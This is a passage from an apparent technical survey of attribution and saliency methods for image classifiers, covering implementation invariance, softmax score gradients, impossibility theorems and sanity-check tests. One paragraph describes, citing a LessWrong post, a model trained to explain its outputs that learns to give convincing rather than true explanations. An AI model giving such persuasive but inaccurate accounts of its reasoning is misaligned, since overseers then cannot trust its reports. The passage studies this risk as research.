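The first premise agrees with the usual definition. Schinagl and colleagues define an attribution method, for a given classifier, as a function that takes an image and a class and returns one number per location. Someone must first choose the settings that fix this function, such as the baseline for integrated gradients or the layer for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad also needs a fixed sequence of random numbers. The same weights, image and class then always give the same map.

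The second premise is hard to dispute, since a program that computes f(x) can go on to compute something else. The map is then an output of F and not of f, but F contains f unchanged, and where the model ends is partly a matter of convention. For example, the softmax is also a fixed formula applied to the class scores, and most people would count its probabilities as outputs of the model.

The argument is therefore sound, but it establishes little, because it applies equally to an edge detector. A simple edge detector subtracts the brightness of each pixel from that of the next. For a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 200 and 200, it gives 0, 190 and 0, which marks the boundary between dark and light. This still counts as a fixed function of the weights, the image and the class, although its output depends only on the image. A developer can attach it to any image classifier, and the combined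 model will output an edge map along with the label.

The line drawing explains nothing about the label. It would be the same for "cat" and "dog", even if every weight in the classifier were random. It might still look convincing, because edges often trace the outline of the object. The argument doesn't require the map to be connected to the decision, so its conclusion is true but too weak to support trust in a heatmap.

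Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, their guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their first principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its results, whether or not these are correct, informative or intelligible. Separate principles cover understandability and accuracy. They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can misdescribe how it reached a right answer or accurately describe how it reached a wrong one.

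Some explanation methods in use are similar to the edge detector. OpenVINO's toolkit includes a method called Activation Map, which averages all the feature maps at each position and ignores the layers that turn them into class scores. In the CAM example it gives 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the top left and bottom right corners look equally important, although one raises the class score and the other lowers it. OpenVINO's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a guide to a related product, lists a second method that ignores these layers, Eigen-CAM. Both methods depend on the weights of the earlier layers, unlike an edge detector, but neither can give different maps for different classes.

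Activation Map nevertheless does well on some common measures. In OpenVINO's tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, it scored 87.0% in the "pointing game", which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the object. Recipro-CAM scored 89.5%. Activation Map did slightly better than Recipro-CAM on the test that adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image, but clearly worse on the test that removes them. Its good scores are probably due to many ImageNet photographs having one main object, where most of the network's activity is concentrated. With a small transformer in place of ResNet-18, Activation Map's pointing score was only 56.6%, against 89.9% for the transformer version of Recipro-CAM.

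### What an extra output can add

Even a good explanation contains no information beyond the inputs it is computed from. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define an explanation as a function of the model's input features and its prediction. They consider an ideal decision-maker, who knows how all the available signals relate to the state of the world and draws every valid conclusion from them. They prove that if this decision-maker already has the features and the prediction, adding the explanation does not improve their decisions on average.

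In one of their examples, a physician has to decide on a biopsy using a chest radiograph, a model's risk score and a heatmap. The radiograph and the score together determine the heatmap, so seeing it would not change an ideal physician's estimate of the probability of disease. By the same reasoning, the score itself would not change her estimate if she had everything that went into it.

Real physicians cannot extract everything that a radiograph contains, and Guo and colleagues attribute the value of explanations to this limit. A heatmap can direct attention to a shadow that a tired reader would have missed. The proof also concerns decisions about the patient, made by someone who already knows how the model's outputs relate to disease. A person who doesn't know the classifier's weights can still learn about the classifier from its maps, as the researchers who found the source tag did.

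An extended output is thus useful because it puts existing information into a form that people can use. A misleading map can likewise do harm, because a real physician might look at the wrong part of the radiograph, even though an ideal one would ignore the map.

### Two meanings of "inferred"

Saying that a model infers its explanation just as it infers the label can be misleading, because "infer" has two meanings. In machine learning, inference means running a trained model on new data, so anything the program computes during that run is inferred in this sense, including the output of an edge detector. In statistics and everyday speech, inferring something means estimating its unknown true value from evidence.

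A label is inferred in both senses, because the network computes "horse" and that label is an estimate of what the photograph shows, which can be wrong. A gradient is also computed during the run, but it doesn't estimate anything. The toy network's gradient at (2, 1) is exactly (4, −2), and there is no separate true value it could differ from.

Errors arise when people interpret the numbers. Gradient times input gives the toy network's first pixel a value of 8, and the arithmetic is correct, but occlusion showed that the score would not fall by 8 without that pixel. Similarly, the claim "the network relied on the horse" can be false even when the program has calculated the heatmap correctly.

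In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) regard explanations as statistics of complicated functions, comparable to the summary numbers that statisticians compute from data. Suppose five people earn 20, 20, 20, 20 and 120 thousand dollars. Their mean income is 40 thousand, but a typical member of the group does not earn that much. Bordt and colleagues argue that researchers have to work out how an explanation relates to the questions people ask, and that papers on explanation methods barely discuss this.

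Amortised explanations are inferred in both senses, because they estimate the result of a slower calculation. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains models of time series, has an exact method that removes parts of a series in many orders. With ten parts, each order takes 11 evaluations of the model. A second network learns to estimate these attributions in one forward pass, but its estimates are somewhat less faithful. The first design of this network needed an extra input marking the position in time. Without that input, it learned only to return the average attribution, which is an output but contains nothing specific to the series being explained.

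An amortised explanation can therefore mislead a user because the network reproduces the slow calculation badly, or because the user misunderstands what that calculation measures. A taught explanation estimates what a person would have written, so it can match people's explanations perfectly and still be wrong about the model.

### Three conditions for an informative output

An extra output is informative about a decision only if the model determines the output, the output depends on what determined the decision, and someone can check it.

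The edge detector's output can't count as an extra output of the model, because it depends only on the image. Other methods depend partly on choices made by the person who runs them. With integrated gradients, for instance, the toy network's values changed with the baseline. A developer can make the map reproducible by fixing the baseline in advance and reporting it, but the baseline is still the developer's choice. It also matters whether "the model" means its weights or only its predictions, since two networks can make identical predictions using different internal calculations.

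An output can depend on the model without showing what determined the decision. Suppose the two class weights in the CAM example change from 2 and −1 to −1 and 2. The score is still 1, but the evidence for the class moves from the top left corner to the bottom right. CAM changes from 8, 0, 0 and −4 to −4, 0, 0 and 8. Activation Map still gives 2, 0, 0 and 2 because it never uses the class weights. An explanation that repeats the label changes whenever the decision changes, but it contains nothing about what led to the decision.

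In the lung networks, the diagnosis and the attribute ratings came from separate branches that split off from the same early layers. The developers took this as a reason to think that the ratings explained the diagnosis. Elton objects that they gave no evidence that the two were related. Sharing early layers is not enough to make the ratings an explanation, because the diagnosis branch could be using features that have nothing to do with roundness or spiky edges.

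He proposes a test based on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For each unit Lᵢ in the layer where the branches divide, the test multiplies the information that the unit shares with the diagnosis D by the information that it shares with an attribute A:

relatedness of A = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) · MI(Lᵢ, A)

A unit that shares 0.5 bits with the diagnosis and 0.4 bits with spikiness adds 0.2 to the total, while a unit informative about only one of them adds nothing. A total near zero would be strong evidence that the attribute does not explain the diagnosis. A high total is harder to interpret, because the diagnosis branch may not depend on a unit but on another one that tends to rise and fall with it. To check, a researcher would have to change the unit's activation and see whether the diagnosis changes.

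Elton also suggests training a second model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes alone. If this second model is less accurate than the original network, the network must be using something the attributes leave out.

Checking an explanation is harder than checking a prediction, because there is usually no test set of correct explanations. Phillips and colleagues noted in 2021 that standard measures of accuracy existed for decisions but were still being developed for explanations. People can, however, derive a consequence from an explanation and test it, as the researchers did when they cut out the source tag and pasted it elsewhere.

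Without such a test, training can make explanations less reliable. The LessWrong forum post *introduction to inaccessible information* considers a model that people train to explain its own outputs. If they can't tell true explanations from false but convincing ones, they will reward both, and the model may learn to give whichever is most convincing. Lipton warns of the same outcome when developers optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands. He compares it to admissions officers who credit their decisions to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason is racial or gender discrimination.

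## Whether the model's predictions determine the map

Two classifiers that return the same probabilities for every image should get the same map if "the model" means only its predictions, but their maps may differ if "the model" also includes the internal calculation.

### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance is the axiom that networks with equal outputs for every input must get identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, so it should not depend on how a program calculates that output. A network may also have more parameters than its function needs, so several parameter settings can produce the same function. Training may end at any of these settings, depending for instance on its random starting values, and Sundararajan and colleagues do not want a map to depend on which one it reaches. Lundstrom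 and Razaviyayn write that attributions may carry information about the network's architecture if the axiom does not hold.

The plain gradient satisfies the axiom because a derivative depends only on the function, not on how a program computes that function. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values also satisfy it because they use only the function's outputs or derivatives.

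CAM does not satisfy it. Suppose a developer adds a layer that mirrors the last feature maps from left to right just before the average pooling. Mirroring doesn't change the means, so every class score stays the same for every image. But the CAM from the earlier example, with 8 in the top left corner and −4 in the bottom right, now has 8 in the top right and −4 in the bottom left.

### Adding the same term to every class score

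The axiom requires equal outputs, but it matters whether "output" means the class scores or the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function of the image to every class score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can change each score's gradient arbitrarily.

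Suppose a network has two classes with scores x1 and x2, and a second network adds 10·x3 to both. For the input (2, 1, 3), the results are:

| | Original network | With 10·x3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | 2 and 1 | 32 and 31 |
| Probability of the first class | 73% | 73% |
| Gradient of the first score | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 10) |
| Gradient of the first score minus the second | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

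The third pixel does not affect any prediction, yet in Simonyan's map for the second network it would be ten times as bright as the first pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single class score and its gradient are "meaningless on their own". Ordinary training does not prevent the problem, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same term to every score leaves them unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023) note in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that two training runs could therefore produce the same probabilities with very different score gradients.

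This makes it puzzling that gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class, so the gradient shows what would make the image more typical. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, while making this measure fit the real images more closely. The gradient maps became clearer, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. When they made the fit worse instead, the maps became noisier and accuracy was 74.9%.

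The clearer maps were also better than the ordinary network's gradients at finding pixels that could be removed with little effect on that network's output. A clear gradient map may therefore reflect what a class looks like more than how this particular network separates it from other classes.

### Explaining the difference between scores

The obvious reply is that the map should explain the difference between class scores, because a class wins by scoring higher than the others. In the example, the gradient of this difference is (1, −1, 0) for both networks, so the third pixel correctly gets zero. Lerma and Lucas show that the gradient of a probability is also unaffected by the shared term, because that term is multiplied by one minus the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero.

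When there are more than two classes, the gradient of a class's probability points in the same direction as the gradient of

S_c − Σ α_k·S_k, summed over the other classes k

The weights α are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. For three classes with scores of 6, 4 and 1, a map for the first class gives the second a weight of 0.95 and the third a weight of 0.05. The map therefore mostly explains why the network scores the first class above the second. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves a matching result for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. A map computed from the class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's own map and the other classes' maps.

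Finer-CAM also explains a difference between two class scores, but by default it subtracts only 0.6 times the similar class's score. That would leave 40% of any term the two scores share.

The choice of quantity also matters in trained networks. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated experiments that Wang and Wang published in 2022. They tested nine networks on images with tiny changes that followed the signs of different gradient maps. Changes based on the plain score gradient mainly raised the class score, while changes based on the weighted difference raised the probability and the accuracy.

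They also used bird photographs for which a network gave its second choice a probability above 10%. For each of the top two classes, they kept the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favourable and blurred the rest. The numbers below are the class's average share of the two classes' combined probability:

| Class | Original photograph | Regions from the plain score | Regions from the weighted difference |
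|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| Second most probable | 29% | 46% | 76% |

However, the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 labels a photograph "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when computed from the score but not when computed from the probability. Cai proposes explaining the score plus the logarithm of the probability, but this brings back the shared term, and the third pixel's derivative in the earlier example would again be 10. Using the weighted difference of scores directly avoids both problems, since it leaves out the factor that shrinks.

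### Two networks that compute the same function

Maps can differ even when the class scores themselves are equal. Suppose that every input satisfies x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0. The following two networks then both compute x1 + x2:

- the one-unit network: ReLU(x1 + x2)
- the two-unit network: ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(2·x2)

At (2, 1), both networks have a score of 3 and a gradient of (1, 1). Layer-wise relevance propagation with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions, gives them different maps. In the one-unit network, the pixels contribute 2 and 1, so their relevance is (2, 1). In the two-unit network, the unit for x1 − x2 has a relevance of 1, which all goes to x1 because only x1 contributes positively. The other unit has a relevance of 2, which all goes to x2. The pixels' relevance is therefore (1, 2), the reverse of the first result, although the two networks make the same predictions.

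| Method, for the input (2, 1) | One-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Relevance, basic rule | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Relevance, α = 1 and β = 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Occlusion with zero | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |

Occlusion differs for another reason. Removing x1 gives the input (0, 1), which violates the condition x1 ≥ x2. On that input, the networks return 1 and 2. Similarly, two classifiers might agree on every real photograph but disagree once a grey square covers part of it, and their occlusion maps would then differ. Implementation invariance does not rule this out, because it applies only to networks that agree on every possible input.

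Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that do agree on every input:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks return 1 for the input (3, 1). Suppose a relevance rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to its inputs and gives nothing to the constant. In f, the last unit receives 3 and −1 from the pixels, so their relevance is 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the constant reduces the 3 to 2 before the last unit, so the pixels' relevance is 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

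Sundararajan and colleagues consider such a disagreement a defect in the rule. If a developer retrained a classifier and got the same function, the map's bright spot could still move from one pixel to another, and a user could wrongly conclude that the classifier now responds to different things.

Alternatively, one can argue that the map correctly reflects a difference inside the networks. The two-unit network has a unit that responds only to x2, and the one-unit network does not. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, stress that we can infer nothing about internal structure from identical behaviour, because many mechanisms can produce it. They are concerned with scientists who want to learn about nature from a model, but by the same logic, an explanation of a network's mechanism has to be able to differ between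 networks that behave alike.

This defence works for explanations of mechanism in general, but it gives little support to the map (1, 2). In the two-unit network, x2 subtracts 1 from one unit and adds 2 to the other. The rule drops the subtraction, so it describes the mechanism incompletely. The map does not identify the mechanism either, since a network that computes a different function, ReLU(0.5·x1 + 2·x2), gets the same map at (2, 1). A reader would learn more about the internal calculation from the activations and weights, and the rule is defective as a way of showing how the predictions depend on the pixels.

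Changing how images are stored can also change a map. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks for handwritten digits that make the same predictions. One takes images with black stored as 0 and white as 1, and the other takes images with black stored as −1 and white as 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input differs, because it gives zero to every black pixel in the first network and to every white pixel in the second. Integrated gradients also differs if the baseline is zero in both networks, but agrees if the baseline is a black image in both. The maps differ when zero is used to mean "absent", because zero is black in one network and white in the other.

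Srinivas and Fleuret cite experiments in which the maps of trained networks also changed while their predictions stayed the same. Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar gradients either, because a narrow enough ripple can change a function's slope by 10 without ever changing its value by more than 0.001.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about behaviour

People also reason from the map to the model's behaviour. They may assume, for example, that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can fail completely for linear methods that satisfy the completeness axiom. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

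Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

The problem appears in three small models that each have one input. With a baseline of 0, completeness alone determines the attribution at x = 2, which is f(2) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(2) | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
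| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top two models have the same attribution, but raising x slightly increases one model's output and decreases the other's. The last model is identical to the top one for every x above 1, but its attribution is 0. So a positive attribution doesn't mean that raising the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

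The general theorem concerns how a model behaves when one feature varies within a chosen range around its present value. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside that range, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and attributions do reveal how linear models behave.

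Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for every local behaviour and every attribution value, some model has both. If a user tries to tell rising models from falling ones by the attributions alone, the percentages of each that the user identifies correctly add up to at most 100% in the worst case, which tossing a coin also achieves, with 50% for each.

Bilodeau and colleagues also examine how often attributions fail outside the worst case. In a family of very simple random models, they find that the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output and if the output was unusually responsive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment.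 Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

The image experiments treated single pixels as features and varied each by up to 10% of its range. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a heatmap can find a larger region that matters, such as the source tag in the horse photographs. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but their guarantee does not apply to larger changes.

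They propose naming the behaviour of interest and testing for it by running the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The test runs the model on random values within that range and reports an effect if any of them changes the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs detect such an effect in one feature with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and never raise a false alarm. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary together, detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

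A narrower question can take much less computation to answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested one specific change by cutting the source tag out of the horse photographs. This test needs only one additional run of the model per photograph.

### Whether any explanation is the correct one

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, make a more radical argument about situations in which the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests, such as a bank and a customer whose loan application it has refused. The customer needs a true explanation to contest the decision, but they argue that a complicated model contains no unique true reason for an explanation to match.

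They argue from the fact that there is no mathematically unique way to measure how much each feature contributed. They applied four methods to one person's data and the same income-prediction model. SHAP gave a large value to the first of 12 features, while DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, ranked the ninth feature highest. Changing the data that SHAP uses for comparison can shift almost all the credit from one feature to another. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both.

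Tests can rule out bad methods, such as those that ignore the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that no fact then settles which of the remaining explanations is more correct, just as no fact settles which of two ways of grouping data is. A bank can therefore choose whichever plausible explanation suits it, and the customer cannot prove that explanation wrong.

One reply is that a precisely stated question has a correct answer. In the toy network at (2, 1), setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 5, and the score's rate of change with respect to that pixel is 4. Both numbers are correct, and they seem to conflict only if someone calls each "the importance of the first pixel". Bordt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different methods may measure different aspects of a model, but they regard this variety as the source of the problem. Their argument shows that "Which feature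 mattered most?" has no definite answer until someone specifies what "mattered" means, but it doesn't show that every explanation is equally correct.

The reply does not protect the customer if the bank chooses the question, because the bank could report an accurate number that has nothing to do with her complaint. She, a regulator or a court would have to set the question, for example whether the model would have approved the loan if her income had been €10,000 higher and nothing else had changed. An examiner can find the answer by running the model twice, and Bordt and colleagues themselves recommend that examiners test the model directly and ignore the bank's explanations. The answer must be the same for any two models that always make the same predictions, however differently they work inside.

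## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

Running the model can also show whether a heatmap is faithful to it, which looking at the heatmap can't do because an unfaithful map can still look plausible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of an edge detector with maps from several common methods, and some of them looked strikingly similar. The edges even fell on features that seemed relevant to the predicted class.

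Different methods can produce conflicting maps for the same prediction. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares several such maps for one medical scan. Gradients and occlusion highlight a narrow region low in the image, while a version of Grad-CAM highlights a much wider area. A viewer can't tell which map to believe just by looking, so researchers change the network or the image and measure what happens.

### Randomising weights and labels

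If a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Continue downward, layer by layer, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

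They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. Their largest network, Inception v3, ranked the right class in its top five for 93.9% of ImageNet test images, and they randomised it from top to bottom in 17 stages. The smaller networks classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If the maps stayed the same after a network was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, they could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

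| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive values |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

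Guided Grad-CAM also stayed almost the same when the model's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM cannot help with tasks that depend on the model, such as finding its faults.

The verdict on gradient times input and integrated gradients depends on how one measures similarity. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but only if the maps kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar for much longer. A four-pixel image shows why:

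| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| First random gradient | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Second random gradient | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| First product | 0 | 0 | 3 | −4.5 |
| Second product | 0 | 0 | −2 | 5.4 |

The two gradients are unrelated, but the absolute values of their products with the image rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, it is −1. Multiplying by the image copies its structure into both maps, so a viewer who looks only at brightness sees the same object in both.

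Even a plain gradient can trace the edges in an image when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network of one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. For example, a one-dimensional version could have the arbitrary filter weights −3 and 2 and take a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200 and 200. In the flat areas, the filter gives −10 or −200, so the ReLU outputs 0. At the step from 10 to 200, the filter gives −30 + 400 = 370, which the ReLU passes through. The gradient is therefore 0, 0, −3, 2, 0 and 0, so it is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge.

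### Does a failed test condemn the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may decide the outcome. A photograph of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network's output may well depend mostly on it. The correct maps for the trained and untrained networks would then be similar, and their similarity would not be evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, could produce the same effect.

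To separate the method's effect from the task's, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the halved digits from the whole ones. For a whole digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from an untrained network's. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to learned weights, although it hardly did so in the original experiments. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, because both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation can pass it.

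Yona and Greenfeld's result is compatible with the finding of Sixt and colleagues that guided backpropagation barely distinguishes classes. Sixt and colleagues changed the class while keeping the same network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld changed the training, which can alter every layer.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them have a stake in the test's validity because they had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly on it, but their arguments can be checked independently.

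One objection concerns noise. A common similarity measure, SSIM, compares small patches of two maps. Part of its formula, leaving out a small constant, is

2 × covariance of the patches / (variance of the first + variance of the second)

If both patches have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, this factor is 0.5. If they are unrelated noise, the factor is 0, so a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would get an excellent score. Gradient maps contain a lot of noise, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

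The other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of units, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, when the strong group's total contribution to a randomised unit is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it in at most about 3% of random draws.

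Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, and its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should also stay similar in such a case. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

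### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods then did worse, as expected if noise had been helping them. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so most of the gap remained after this amount of smoothing.

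Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the values of a map into bins and calculates their entropy, which is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has become random:

(entropy of the new map − entropy of the original map) / entropy of the original map

If 90% of the original values fall into one bin and 10% into another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomisation changes the split to 50% and 50%, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the score is about 1.13. The test detects both edge detectors, which score exactly 0 because their maps don't change, and pure noise, which scores about 0 because it is equally disordered each time. However, the test relies on the assumption that a random network should give a more complex map, and a rise in complexity doesn't prove that the original map was right.

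The choice of measure still matters in 2026. *qZACH-ViT* describes a small transformer that produces its own map. After complete randomisation, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones, where 1 means the same pattern. But the top 10% of positions overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (5, 5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their brightest points are at opposite ends.

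Researchers have become more careful with the test as a result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions instead of SSIM, because of Binder and colleagues' objections. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16, but treats the result only as a complement to other tests. Even a pass proves little about a particular map. Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A formula that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because randomising the weights would change the pattern.

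### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and leave the trained network as it is. A deletion test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. Each test's result is summarised by the area under the curve of probability against the number of pixels removed or added.

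Suppose a photograph has four regions of equal size. A network's probability for "horse" starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.5 if the head is visible and by 0.3 if the body is visible. Grass and sky have no effect. Map A ranks the regions head, body, grass, sky, and map B ranks them grass, head, sky, body.

| Regions removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
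| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Map A does better on both tests, with a smaller area for deletion and a larger one for insertion. But the tests use only the order of the pixels. For the toy network at (2, 1), the basic relevance rule gives (8, −2) and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives (5, 1). Both rank x1 first, so they would get identical results, even though x2 counts against the class under the first rule and supports it under the second.

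These tests can also contradict the randomisation tests. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues covered the 30 highest-ranked regions one after another. The predicted probability fell much faster when guided backpropagation or several versions of relevance propagation ranked the regions than when the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. The choice of photographs may partly explain this, since a map that ignores the class can still do well on images with one main object, as OpenVINO's Activation Map did.

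A more basic difficulty is that a photograph with black holes in it looks like nothing in the training data. The probability may fall because the network has lost the horse's head, or because the hole itself confuses it. Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Binder and colleagues replaced each region with a patch from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes the texture. The result is less strange than a black square, though still not a natural photograph.
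- Elisha and colleagues used black pixels but repeated their tests with blurring, random noise and other replacements. The overall trends stayed the same, which makes it less likely that one kind of hole had determined their results.
- Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining in 2018. As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains, their test removes the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trains entirely new classifiers on what is left. If those pixels mattered, the new classifiers should be much less accurate.

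Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it changes which model the test examines. If researchers removed the source tag from all the horse photographs and trained the older classifier again, the new classifier could learn to recognise the horses themselves and remain accurate. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that the tag had not mattered to the original classifier. Retraining measures whether the remaining pixels are enough to learn the label from, not which pixels the original classifier used.

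### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by designing a task so that they know in advance what an accurate network must use, as Yona and Greenfeld did in two more experiments.

One test used images of handwritten digits, each with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify the addition and another learned to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy on new images. Because the addition could not be predicted from the digit, each network had to use a different part of the picture. In the examples shown, the gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right part for each network.

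The other experiment used pairs of small photographs, one from a first group of classes (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream and gondola) and one from a second group (wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone and baboon). Their positions were random, and the correct label was always the class from the first group. For an espresso and a baboon, the answer was "espresso", and the baboon was irrelevant.

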